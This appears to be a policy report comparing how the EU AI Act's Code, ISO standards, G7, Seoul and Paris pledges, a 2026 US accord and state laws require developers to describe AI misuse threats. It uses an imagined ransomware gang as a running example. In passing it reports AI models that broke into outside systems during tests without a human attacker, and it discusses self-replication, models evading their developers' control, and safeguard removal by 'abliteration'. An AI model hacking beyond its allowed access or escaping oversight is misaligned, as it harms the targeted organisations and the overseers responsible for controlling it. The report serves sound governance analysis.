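All these European drafts are for high-risk AI systems. A company that makes only a general-purpose language model falls under different articles, and CEN and CENELEC do not seem to be writing a harmonised standard for those. Portail Qualité's July list of major European projects includes none specifically for general-purpose models. The Commission has delayed the launch of such standards to test the Code of Practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

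CEN and CENELEC have little capacity for AI standards work that the Commission has not requested. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in September 2025 they postponed all new AI proposals not directly linked to the Commission's existing request until the enquiries on the requested standards were over.

Internationally, ISO and IEC have approved ISO/IEC 26200, a project on evaluating large language models that is to cover testing methods, risk management and security. They are also preparing ISO/IEC TS 25568, which gives guidance on risks in generative AI. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on benchmark tests and red-teaming for generative AI. These could eventually give developers common test methods, but on their own they would carry no presumption of conformity in Europe.

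A European standard for general-purpose models would largely take over the Code's legal role. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. Developers who follow the standard would then be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If it covered testing but not incident reports, for example, they would need another way to show that they report incidents properly.

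The change could also lower expectations. In the Code, "state of the art" means something beyond accepted best practice, but in the draft risk management standard it means generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. If a standard for general-purpose models used the draft's definition, developers might be able to meet it with a risk modelling method that would be out of date under the Code. The Code's definition is better for addressing misuse of fast-improving models.

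### Certifying a process without a named attacker

A provider could work through ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 without naming a threat actor, and nothing in the headings or definitions of the European risk management draft would require it to name one. Its file might contain a policy, a risk table, signatures and review dates but not mention a criminal group that is using the product. A customer who saw the certificate could easily assume that the provider had considered criminal misuse.

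The defence is that a general standard is meant for certifying a process, while people who know the field supply the content. The same document has to cover both recruitment software and potato-sorting machines, and a compulsory chapter on terrorists would be irrelevant to the latter. Auditors are also trained to check whether a company follows its procedures, and few could judge whether an extremist group knows enough chemistry to use a model's advice. The risk management draft therefore allows for other standards or regulations that require specific methods for particular systems.

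This is a good defence where a specialised document exists. A developer worried about cyberattacks can add ATT&CK and NIST's cyber appendix to the general process, and one worried about biological weapons can add NIST's biological appendix. The company with the recruitment tool has no equivalent document, so it may use only the general standard.

The defence also gives no reason to leave the question of who might misuse a system out of a process. The EU Code doesn't supply a complete list of attackers, but it requires developers to specify which ones their security should stop. ISO/IEC 27005 has assessors ask who might want to harm an organisation. A general standard could likewise require providers to record who might deliberately misuse the system, or why nobody is likely to, which the maker of the potato sorter could do in one line.

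## The G7 Hiroshima Code, the Seoul Commitments and later pledges

Governments can get companies to sign a page or two of promises in a few weeks, whereas standards take years to write. Four sets of promises deal with misuse: the G7's Hiroshima Code of October 2023, the Seoul Commitments of May 2024, an American accord of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026. NIST's draft on misuse risk refers to the first two. The EU Code covers largely the same topics as the Seoul Commitments, but it is backed by legal duties under the AI Act.

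### The seven risks in Action 1 of the Hiroshima Code

The G7 published its code on 30 October 2023, the same day that President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The code is voluntary, and companies, universities, charities and public bodies can endorse it, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). It is part of a wider G7 package on AI, which the group's digital ministers endorsed that December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists the code's 11 actions, which range from security controls to research on global challenges.

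Under Action 1 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (official text, Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should test at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders, and document the work. In designing the tests, they commit to "devote attention" to seven risks "as appropriate".

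| Risk | Who causes the harm | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anyone, including non-state actors | The system lowers barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using a weapon |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Not specified | The system helps find or exploit software flaws |
| Health and safety | Not specified | The system controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure |
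| Self-replication | The model itself | It copies itself or trains other models |
| Harm to individuals, communities and society | Not specified | Bias, discrimination or breaches of the law, including privacy law |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights | Not specified | Disinformation or loss of privacy |
| Chain reactions | Not specified | One event affects a whole city, field of activity or community |

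The first, second and fourth rows closely resemble the subjects on which Biden's order required companies to report red-team results. Like the order, the code mentions non-state actors without specifying their skill, money or motive. It also treats accidental and intentional harm together, so a company could comply by testing thoroughly for accidents but not for misuse.

A company following Action 1 therefore has to provide tests and documentation, but the G7 supplies the risk categories. The company doesn't have to describe a threat actor, estimate a likelihood, or trace a pathway beyond the few words in the table. Under Action 2, developers should look for "patterns of misuse" after release, where appropriate. This could produce much better descriptions of attackers, because developers would be looking at real ones.

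### The OECD's questionnaire

For more than a year, outsiders had no common way to find out what a company had done under the code. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework at the G7's request. Organisations answer a seven-part questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers.

The first part covers risk identification. Organisations explain how they define and classify AI risks, how they look for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and how they test a system before it leaves development. They also state whether they use incident reports, outside experts and quantitative or qualitative measures of risk. The questionnaire has no separate question about who might misuse the system or what those people could do without its help.

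Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, and several large Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. The OECD reviewed their answers in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) and found that the organisations combined several methods, including technical assessments and adversarial testing.

Open questions suit organisations this varied, since a telecoms company and the maker of a frontier model face different threats, but they make answers hard to compare. One developer could answer simply that its red team "covers misuse". Another could explain that it gave ten people without laboratory training two weeks to plan an attack with the model's help, and gave another ten only a search engine. The OECD publishes the organisations' own accounts without auditing the tests behind them, so a reader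 can spot a vague answer more easily than a false one.

### Thresholds for intolerable risk at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, such as Mistral AI, G42 and China's Zhipu. More organisations had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated that month.

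AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* notes that companies are expected to manage risks effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it. Two duties under the first of these outcomes directly concern threat models.

The first commitment is to assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. The company should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well safeguards reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". Unlike Article 9 of the AI Act, this wording has no accompanying definition that might exclude misuse by criminals.

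The second commitment is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. The company must monitor how close its model is to a threshold. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. If it can't keep the risk below a threshold, it commits not to develop or deploy the model.

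Those examples are the closest the Seoul text comes to a threat scenario. To write a specific example, a company would almost have to mention what an attacker does and what harm follows, but it could leave out the attacker's skill and resources. It also doesn't have to estimate likelihood, because it may base a threshold on a model's capabilities instead of on risk.

Each company also sets its own thresholds, and the risks can add up. Suppose each of the 20 signatories tolerated a 0.1% chance a year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 2% a year, even though every company had stayed within its limit.

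Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common threshold. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the law firm Freshfields. One example was a model that helps malicious people acquire chemical or biological weapons. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in early 2025, but that summit ended without agreement on any thresholds.

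### Who published a framework, and what it contained

Signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit, but there was some reason to doubt that they would. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had promised at the previous summit to let governments test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access. The British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

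In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed at Seoul or joined later, so 60% of the 20 signatories had kept the most easily checked promise, which was to publish a framework. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu were among the eight not on METR's list. Mistral had signed the EU Code by then, so it must give the AI Office a framework, but the public may see only a summary.

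The twelve frameworks differ widely in how they describe threats. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gave novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That threshold specified an actor, a task and a fixed baseline, whereas OpenAI's cyber threshold didn't specify an attacker.

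Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree create or obtain and deploy a CBRN weapon. In August 2025, xAI instead limited its model to answering fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries". That limit is easy to test, but the number alone doesn't show who would be asking or what they could do with the answer.

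SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks. The lack of a systematic search is especially relevant to misuse, because a company that starts with the usual categories of weapons and cyberattacks may study them well and never notice a threat outside them.

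The grades depend on SaferAI's criteria, which it took from safety-critical industries, and a stricter or more lenient grader would have given different figures. But SaferAI also calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already in use among the twelve. This finding is harder to dismiss because it suggests that competitors' published frameworks contained better versions of many of the weak descriptions.

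### The American accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The two-page document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

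Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
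3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the auditors.

The accord's only provisions on misuse are the three risk areas in the first layer. Companies don't have to name an actor, describe a pathway, estimate a likelihood or set a threshold, so most of them promised less here than they had at Seoul. Much of the interest in the accord came from a series of incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Its sentence on hacking deals with those incidents, which had no human attacker.

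The accord goes further than the Seoul Commitments on verification because every signatory is to have an outside auditor. But auditors who assess whether controls work may have no reason to check whether the company chose the right controls. Suppose a company monitors for questions about making nerve agents. An auditor might try 500 such questions, find that the system catches 490, and report that it works well. If no threat model listed the step of buying the ingredients without attracting attention, the test would not include questions about only that step.

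In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) saw a loophole in the accord's independent assessments and asked who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and might benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair.

At first the accord had no dates, and ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. Each company must form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Reviews by the boards and standards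 for the controls are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The companies will therefore hire auditors before settling the standards for what the auditors will check. This may not matter much if the contracts allow changes. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, co-chairs the task force and oversees the agencies that know most about attackers. The task force would be well placed to give auditors a sanitised threat profile to test against, but none of the four layers requires it to.

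Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse models, but he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is probably the closest thing such a pledge has to an enforcer, because it can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that broke a published safety promise.

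### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists that day's signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four civil society groups, including SaferAI. The declaration stayed open to new signatures. The next day's version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but listed only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

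Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the American accord. The accord's other four signatories appear on neither list of Paris signatories. Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face signed only the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that neither the US nor China signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

The Paris Call's signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains". So far, the Paris Call also lists only risk categories. The framework could specify actors, pathways and likelihoods once it is written.

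The declaration is a little more specific about how attackers get harmful help from a model. Developers acknowledged the risk from people who remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique for removing its tendency to refuse requests. This risk matters most for models that people can download. But the developers promised only to recognise the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models.

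The pledges could eventually let outsiders check much of a company's threat assessment. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, risk assessments and test results. If the format included the attacker's skill, time and tools, readers could see when one company had tested against amateurs and another against professionals. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, since an employee may be the only person able to report that a company left an awkward threat out of its assessment.

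The promise of outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never used outside evaluators could argue that this wording doesn't require it to start. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains none of the shared risk limits that governments had hoped to agree on by early 2025.

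### Publication and vagueness

The main evidence that the pledges worked is the timing of the companies' frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. The other nine companies on METR's list published afterwards, most of them close to the February 2025 deadline. Some might have published anyway, perhaps because they expected regulation, but without the pledge it is hard to explain why so many did so within the same few weeks.

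Published frameworks are useful even when they are poor. Jackson and colleagues found that most companies' cyber thresholds had little basis in threat models, which they could show only because the thresholds were available to read. The frameworks also gave lawmakers something to build on. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which makes part of the Seoul commitments legally binding on them.

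The argument against pledges is that they make vague thresholds safer for companies than careful, precise ones. For example, one company might set its threshold at doubling a biology graduate's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task, while another sets its own at "materially increasing severe biological risk". If a trial then finds that each company's model raises graduates' success rate from 10% to 22%, the first company has crossed its threshold and must add safeguards or hold the model back. The second can argue that the increase is not material, yet both have kept their promise to publish a threshold.

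Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. But law doesn't guarantee that developers will describe threats specifically. A signatory of the EU Code can still write a one-line scenario, although the AI Office can then demand a better one. Nobody has that power over those who signed at Seoul or Paris.

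The evidence that pledges get frameworks published is much stronger than the evidence that they improve them. A pledge could improve frameworks by requiring every misuse threshold to state an actor, a task and a baseline, as OpenAI did for biology in a single sentence. The six companies in the American accord could add that requirement in January, when they settle the standards for their controls.

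## One threat put through every document: shared demands and vague terms

An imaginary gang of four extorts small firms such as dental practices, garages and accountants. They have ordinary computer skills, €20,000 and a year to work. They choose a firm, get into its network, copy its files, lock the originals, demand a ransom and collect it. An AI model does much of the work inside the network but barely helps them collect the ransom. A developer who wrote up this threat under each of NIST's draft, the EU Code, UK AISI's guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments would produce six quite different records.

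### Whether the gang counts at all

The developer first has to decide whether a document covers this kind of crime. UK AISI studies criminal misuse, ISO/IEC 23894 can apply to any risk from AI, and the Hiroshima Code mentions offensive cyber capabilities of any size. The Seoul Commitments concern severe risks, and NIST's draft concerns harm to national security or public safety, which it defines to include economic security, so a single ransom from a garage would hardly qualify.

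The EU Code is the hardest document to apply to this threat. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text, the specified cyber risk is "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The gang's attacks are neither large nor sophisticated, but the same entry includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors and "attack scaling". If a model helped 500 such gangs each attack 100 firms a year, the total would be 50,000 attacks. A developer can therefore leave the threat out if it assesses one gang, but probably not if it assesses all of them.

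### Nine fields in six documents

The table shows what a developer has to write about the gang after deciding that the threat counts. Only the EU Code is backed by law, so a "yes" under any other document means that a developer following it would include the field.

| Field | NIST AI 800-1 | EU Code | UK AISI's steps for safeguards | ISO/IEC 23894 | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
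| Actor | Yes | Only for theft of the model | Recommended | No | No | No |
| Steps | Yes, as a chain of tasks | Yes, as pathways to harm | No | Possible events, in general terms | No | No |
| Model's contribution | Yes, for each task | Yes, from tests | Only what safeguards must prevent | No | Yes, from tests | Yes, from its capabilities |
| Baseline | Yes, including existing models | No | No | No | No | No |
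| Likelihood | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Optional |
| Severity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only the point at which risk is intolerable |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes, with a safety margin | Assumptions, preferably | In general terms | No | No |
| Review date | A plan for updates, no date | At least every six months for the most capable models | A plan for regular reassessment | Regular review, no date | Tests throughout the system's life | Assessment at several stages, no date |
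| Disclosure | Public report without sensitive details | Full report to the AI Office, public summary if necessary | Outside review of the evidence | Reports to managers and other interested parties | Public reports | Public framework |

All six documents include some kind of reassessment and have the developer show its work to someone. Four have the developer state what the model can do. Likelihood and a full account of severity are each firm requirements in three.

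Only NIST's draft asks for a baseline, and only it asks explicitly who would misuse the model. Only the EU Code sets an interval for reviews. UK AISI's column would have more entries if it included the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, which compares a non-expert using the model with a cybersecurity apprentice, but the column leaves it out because it is a research template for one kind of argument.

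The documents therefore agree more on procedure than on what a developer must say about the criminals. Under the Seoul Commitments, a developer could cover the gang in one sentence: "The risk would be intolerable if our model could attack a company's network from start to finish without effective safeguards." Following NIST's draft would take a page or more, including a description of what the gang could already do with tools it can buy. Without that page, a reader can't tell whether the model has changed the risk to the dental practice.

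### "Consider" and "adequate coverage"

Even a document that asks for a field may let the developer decide how much to put in it. In Practice 1.3 of NIST's draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to "account for" the tools attackers already have, but only to "consider" the attackers' motives, capacity and number.

A developer could write, "We considered how many criminals might use the model and judged the risk moderate." Another could estimate from police and insurance records that 300 gangs of this kind operate in its main markets, that most give up if a firm hasn't paid within two weeks, and that easier attacks might attract 60 more gangs. Both have considered the attackers, but the first entry would probably lead to a standard set of security exercises. The estimate of 60 new gangs gives the second developer reason to also test whether beginners can complete a practice attack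 with the model's help.

The developer itself judges whether its list of threat profiles provides "adequate coverage". It might write a thin list with one cyber entry, "criminals attack companies", and explain that this entry covers the cyber category in its safety policy. A more thorough list might separate the gang from a broker who breaks in and sells the access, and from a group that attacks an IT supplier serving 60 small firms.

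Listing the supplier as a target changes the testing a great deal. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, an attempt on one garage yields 0.05 victims on average, but an attempt on the supplier could yield three. A developer with the longer list would build a practice network for the supplier, with connections to its customers, while one with the single entry might test only an isolated office.

### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

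The EU Code requires scenarios to be "appropriate" in number and detail, and a recital adds that the detail should be proportionate to the risk. This is slightly circular, because the developer needs a scenario to find out how large the risk is. A company that assumes the risk is small can justify a short scenario, which is unlikely to reveal that the assumption is wrong.

For the gang, the short scenario might be "Criminals use the model to attack many businesses." A fuller one would describe four people who each supervise dozens of attacks at once against firms with no security staff. Evaluators could test the short scenario with a general hacking benchmark, but for the fuller one they would need to measure how many simultaneous attacks one person can manage before the attacks start to fail.

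The Code measures "state of the art", a seemingly stricter term, against what developers of these models accept as best practice. If most developers model risks with a simple diagram, a slightly better diagram could pass as state of the art, at least until the AI Office objects.

One developer might draw the gang's six stages and mark each "possible" or "not possible" with the model's help. A few successful attempts would be enough to mark a stage "possible". Another developer might build a Bayesian network like the one Jackson and colleagues proposed, which needs a probability for each stage. Measuring a success rate of about 20% to within five percentage points would take roughly 250 attempts at that stage. Both developers could cite recent research for their method, but only the second would notice if a new model raised the success rate from 20% to 35%.

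### "Reasonably foreseeable" and "acceptable"

Foreseeability matters for general-purpose models as well as the high-risk systems covered by Article 9 of the AI Act. Under a recital of the EU Code, an assessment should include the other software people may connect to a model and the computing power they may give it, "as reasonably foreseeable".

A developer could foresee the gang asking for advice in a chat window and test the model with a list of questions. It could also foresee the gang connecting the model to hacking tools and leaving it to run overnight, and would then have to test the model as an agent, with the same tools and plenty of computing power. Assuming the gang would use a chat window was fair in 2023 but became hard to defend in 2025, after a criminal used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations. The term therefore becomes stricter as cases accumulate, but only for methods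 that have already been used and reported.

"Acceptable" gives developers the most room, because both NIST's draft and the EU Code let them choose the level of risk.

An early template from METR shows how much that choice can matter. Under its sample cyber tier, a risk is unacceptable if a model can autonomously carry out attacks as sophisticated and large-scale as a state's operations, for no more than human specialists would cost. A model could help the gang rob thousands of garages without reaching that tier. METR offered the wording as an example for developers to adapt, and wrote in its later *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art.

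A developer that used the sample tier would test its model against a strongly defended network. If it instead decided to accept at most 100 additional successful extortions a year, it would need to test against ordinary, badly maintained networks and estimate how many gangs would use the model.

### How companies have used the room

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), provides the most detailed evidence. It grades twelve companies, explains each grade and quotes the passages behind it. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. None of the twelve published a likelihood or severity score for its risk models, although Cohere rated some harms from Low to Very High without modelling how they would occur.

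The best entries show that specific wording is possible. xAI listed five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Meta described a fully automated attack, at well below black-market prices, on a large company with up-to-date software and strong login security. The gang's victims are much easier to attack than that, so a model could help the gang a great deal without being able to carry out the attack Meta describes. Meta's threshold also applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario.

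Most companies specified less. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing skills. Seven scored 10% or less for committing to a testing schedule. Naver, by contrast, promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

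Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that both had given themselves more discretion.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams would test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams fuller versions of its publications |
| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks | A single, less precise cyber threshold |
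| Google DeepMind | New threat models will lead to an updated safety case | The safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

Two companies are too few to establish a trend, and weaker wording doesn't prove weaker practice. The researchers graded only public commitments, so a company with excellent private threat models could score badly. They also graded whether a commitment existed, not its quality. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

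Other reviews found similar variation but did not grade it in as much detail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks differ in their risk tiers, how often companies test, and how much margin they leave below a threshold. Some mention deleting a model's weights as a last resort, while others mention only a pause in development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, compared companies' practices with the EU Code's measures and found no public framework at three of the companies.

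Clear promises don't guarantee action either. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had been inconsistent in keeping earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

### The case for discretion

Methods for assessing misuse are still new. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that best practices for testing capabilities and measuring misuse were still changing, and that some of its recommendations would not suit every case. If NIST had required one method in January 2025, developers might now be paying for a test that researchers have since abandoned.

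Threats also differ too much for a single testing rule to suit them all. Evaluators can run a model against a copy of a dentist's network hundreds of times in a day. A study of a biological threat may need volunteers, months of laboratory work and a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. Applying a rule designed for that study to the gang would waste effort, and the gang's rule would produce little useful evidence about biology.

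Fixed lists also become outdated quickly. A list of forbidden chatbot questions would have been a sensible test for extortion in 2023, but it would miss an agent that breaks into a network without asking any questions. The EU Code is meant to allow for such changes by recognising other methods that produce equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, also warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a commercial disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally and published a long explanation, so readers can examine its reasons even if they disagree with the decision.

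### The case against it

The main problem with this discretion is that nobody can compare the results. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and test each one 20 times against the gang's target. One assumes that small firms install updates promptly, and its model succeeds once (5%). The other assumes they are months behind, and its model succeeds nine times (45%). The entire difference comes from how each developer described the victim. A customer who saw only the percentages would trust the wrong developer, since the second has probably described small firms more accurately.

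Weak threat models can also pass review, as they can under the ISO/IEC standards. If the developer describes the gang only as "criminals", a reviewer can't show that the test used the wrong attacker.

Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all had provisions that compared a model's risk with what other models already offered, or allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor lacked them. Because companies have discretion over the baseline, once one lowers its standards, the others can say that their own models add less risk. The problem of successive small increases then recurs across the industry, where no company is responsible for the total.

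These objections are strong against leaving fields blank but much weaker against allowing a choice of methods. Researchers may disagree for years about how to estimate the number of gangs, but a developer doesn't need mature science to write "four people with ordinary computer skills, attacking firms without security staff". Much of the vagueness also seems to be a choice, since competitors had already published more specific wording, though what works at one company may not work at another.

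### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Two American states have replaced the vague word "severe" with numbers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework.

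Both laws define a catastrophic risk in much the same way. As Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

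- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This narrows the developer's choice. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's figures were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. A chemical weapon attack that killed 80 people would fall below both companies' figures but above the states'. A developer can no longer leave such an attack out of its framework on the grounds that only larger disasters are severe.

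California's law also sets a partial baseline. It excludes the risk from information that people could already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a library book as an existing source, but not a competitor's chatbot, whereas NIST's draft accepts both.

The gang falls outside the definition, as do several other threats that a thorough misuse threat model would include.

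| Threat | Does it meet the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gang takes $40,000 from each of 300 firms | No | The total is $12 million, in separate incidents, and people direct the attacks |
| One attack through a software supplier costs 30,000 firms $40,000 each | Only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | The total is $1.2 billion |
| A chemical attack kills or seriously injures 40 people | No | There are too few victims |
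| A consultancy uses a model to overturn a referendum | No | Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged |
| Users make sexual images of thousands of people without consent | Probably not | The harm does not come about in any of the three ways |

Some terms remain vague when applied to the supplier attack. In the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. A developer could argue that the people who did the rest provided meaningful oversight, or that they did too little for it to count as such. The more a human attacker supervises the model, the less likely a cyberattack is to meet the definition, even though the victims lose the same amount. The definition also sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so developers decide how unlikely a disaster must be before they leave it out.

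Like the voluntary pledges, the penalties may encourage vague wording, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every three months. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In New York, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

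New York's attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November to enforce the state's RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the state's public records law won't apply to those reports. Outsiders may therefore be unable to use them to check whether a company's threat model included the attack that occurred.

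One case has already fallen outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hack, which had no human attacker, and that Scott Wiener, the politician behind the law, called this a mistake. On 18 November, the state set out next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If the new standards keep that definition, developers will still have no duty under them to mention the gang.
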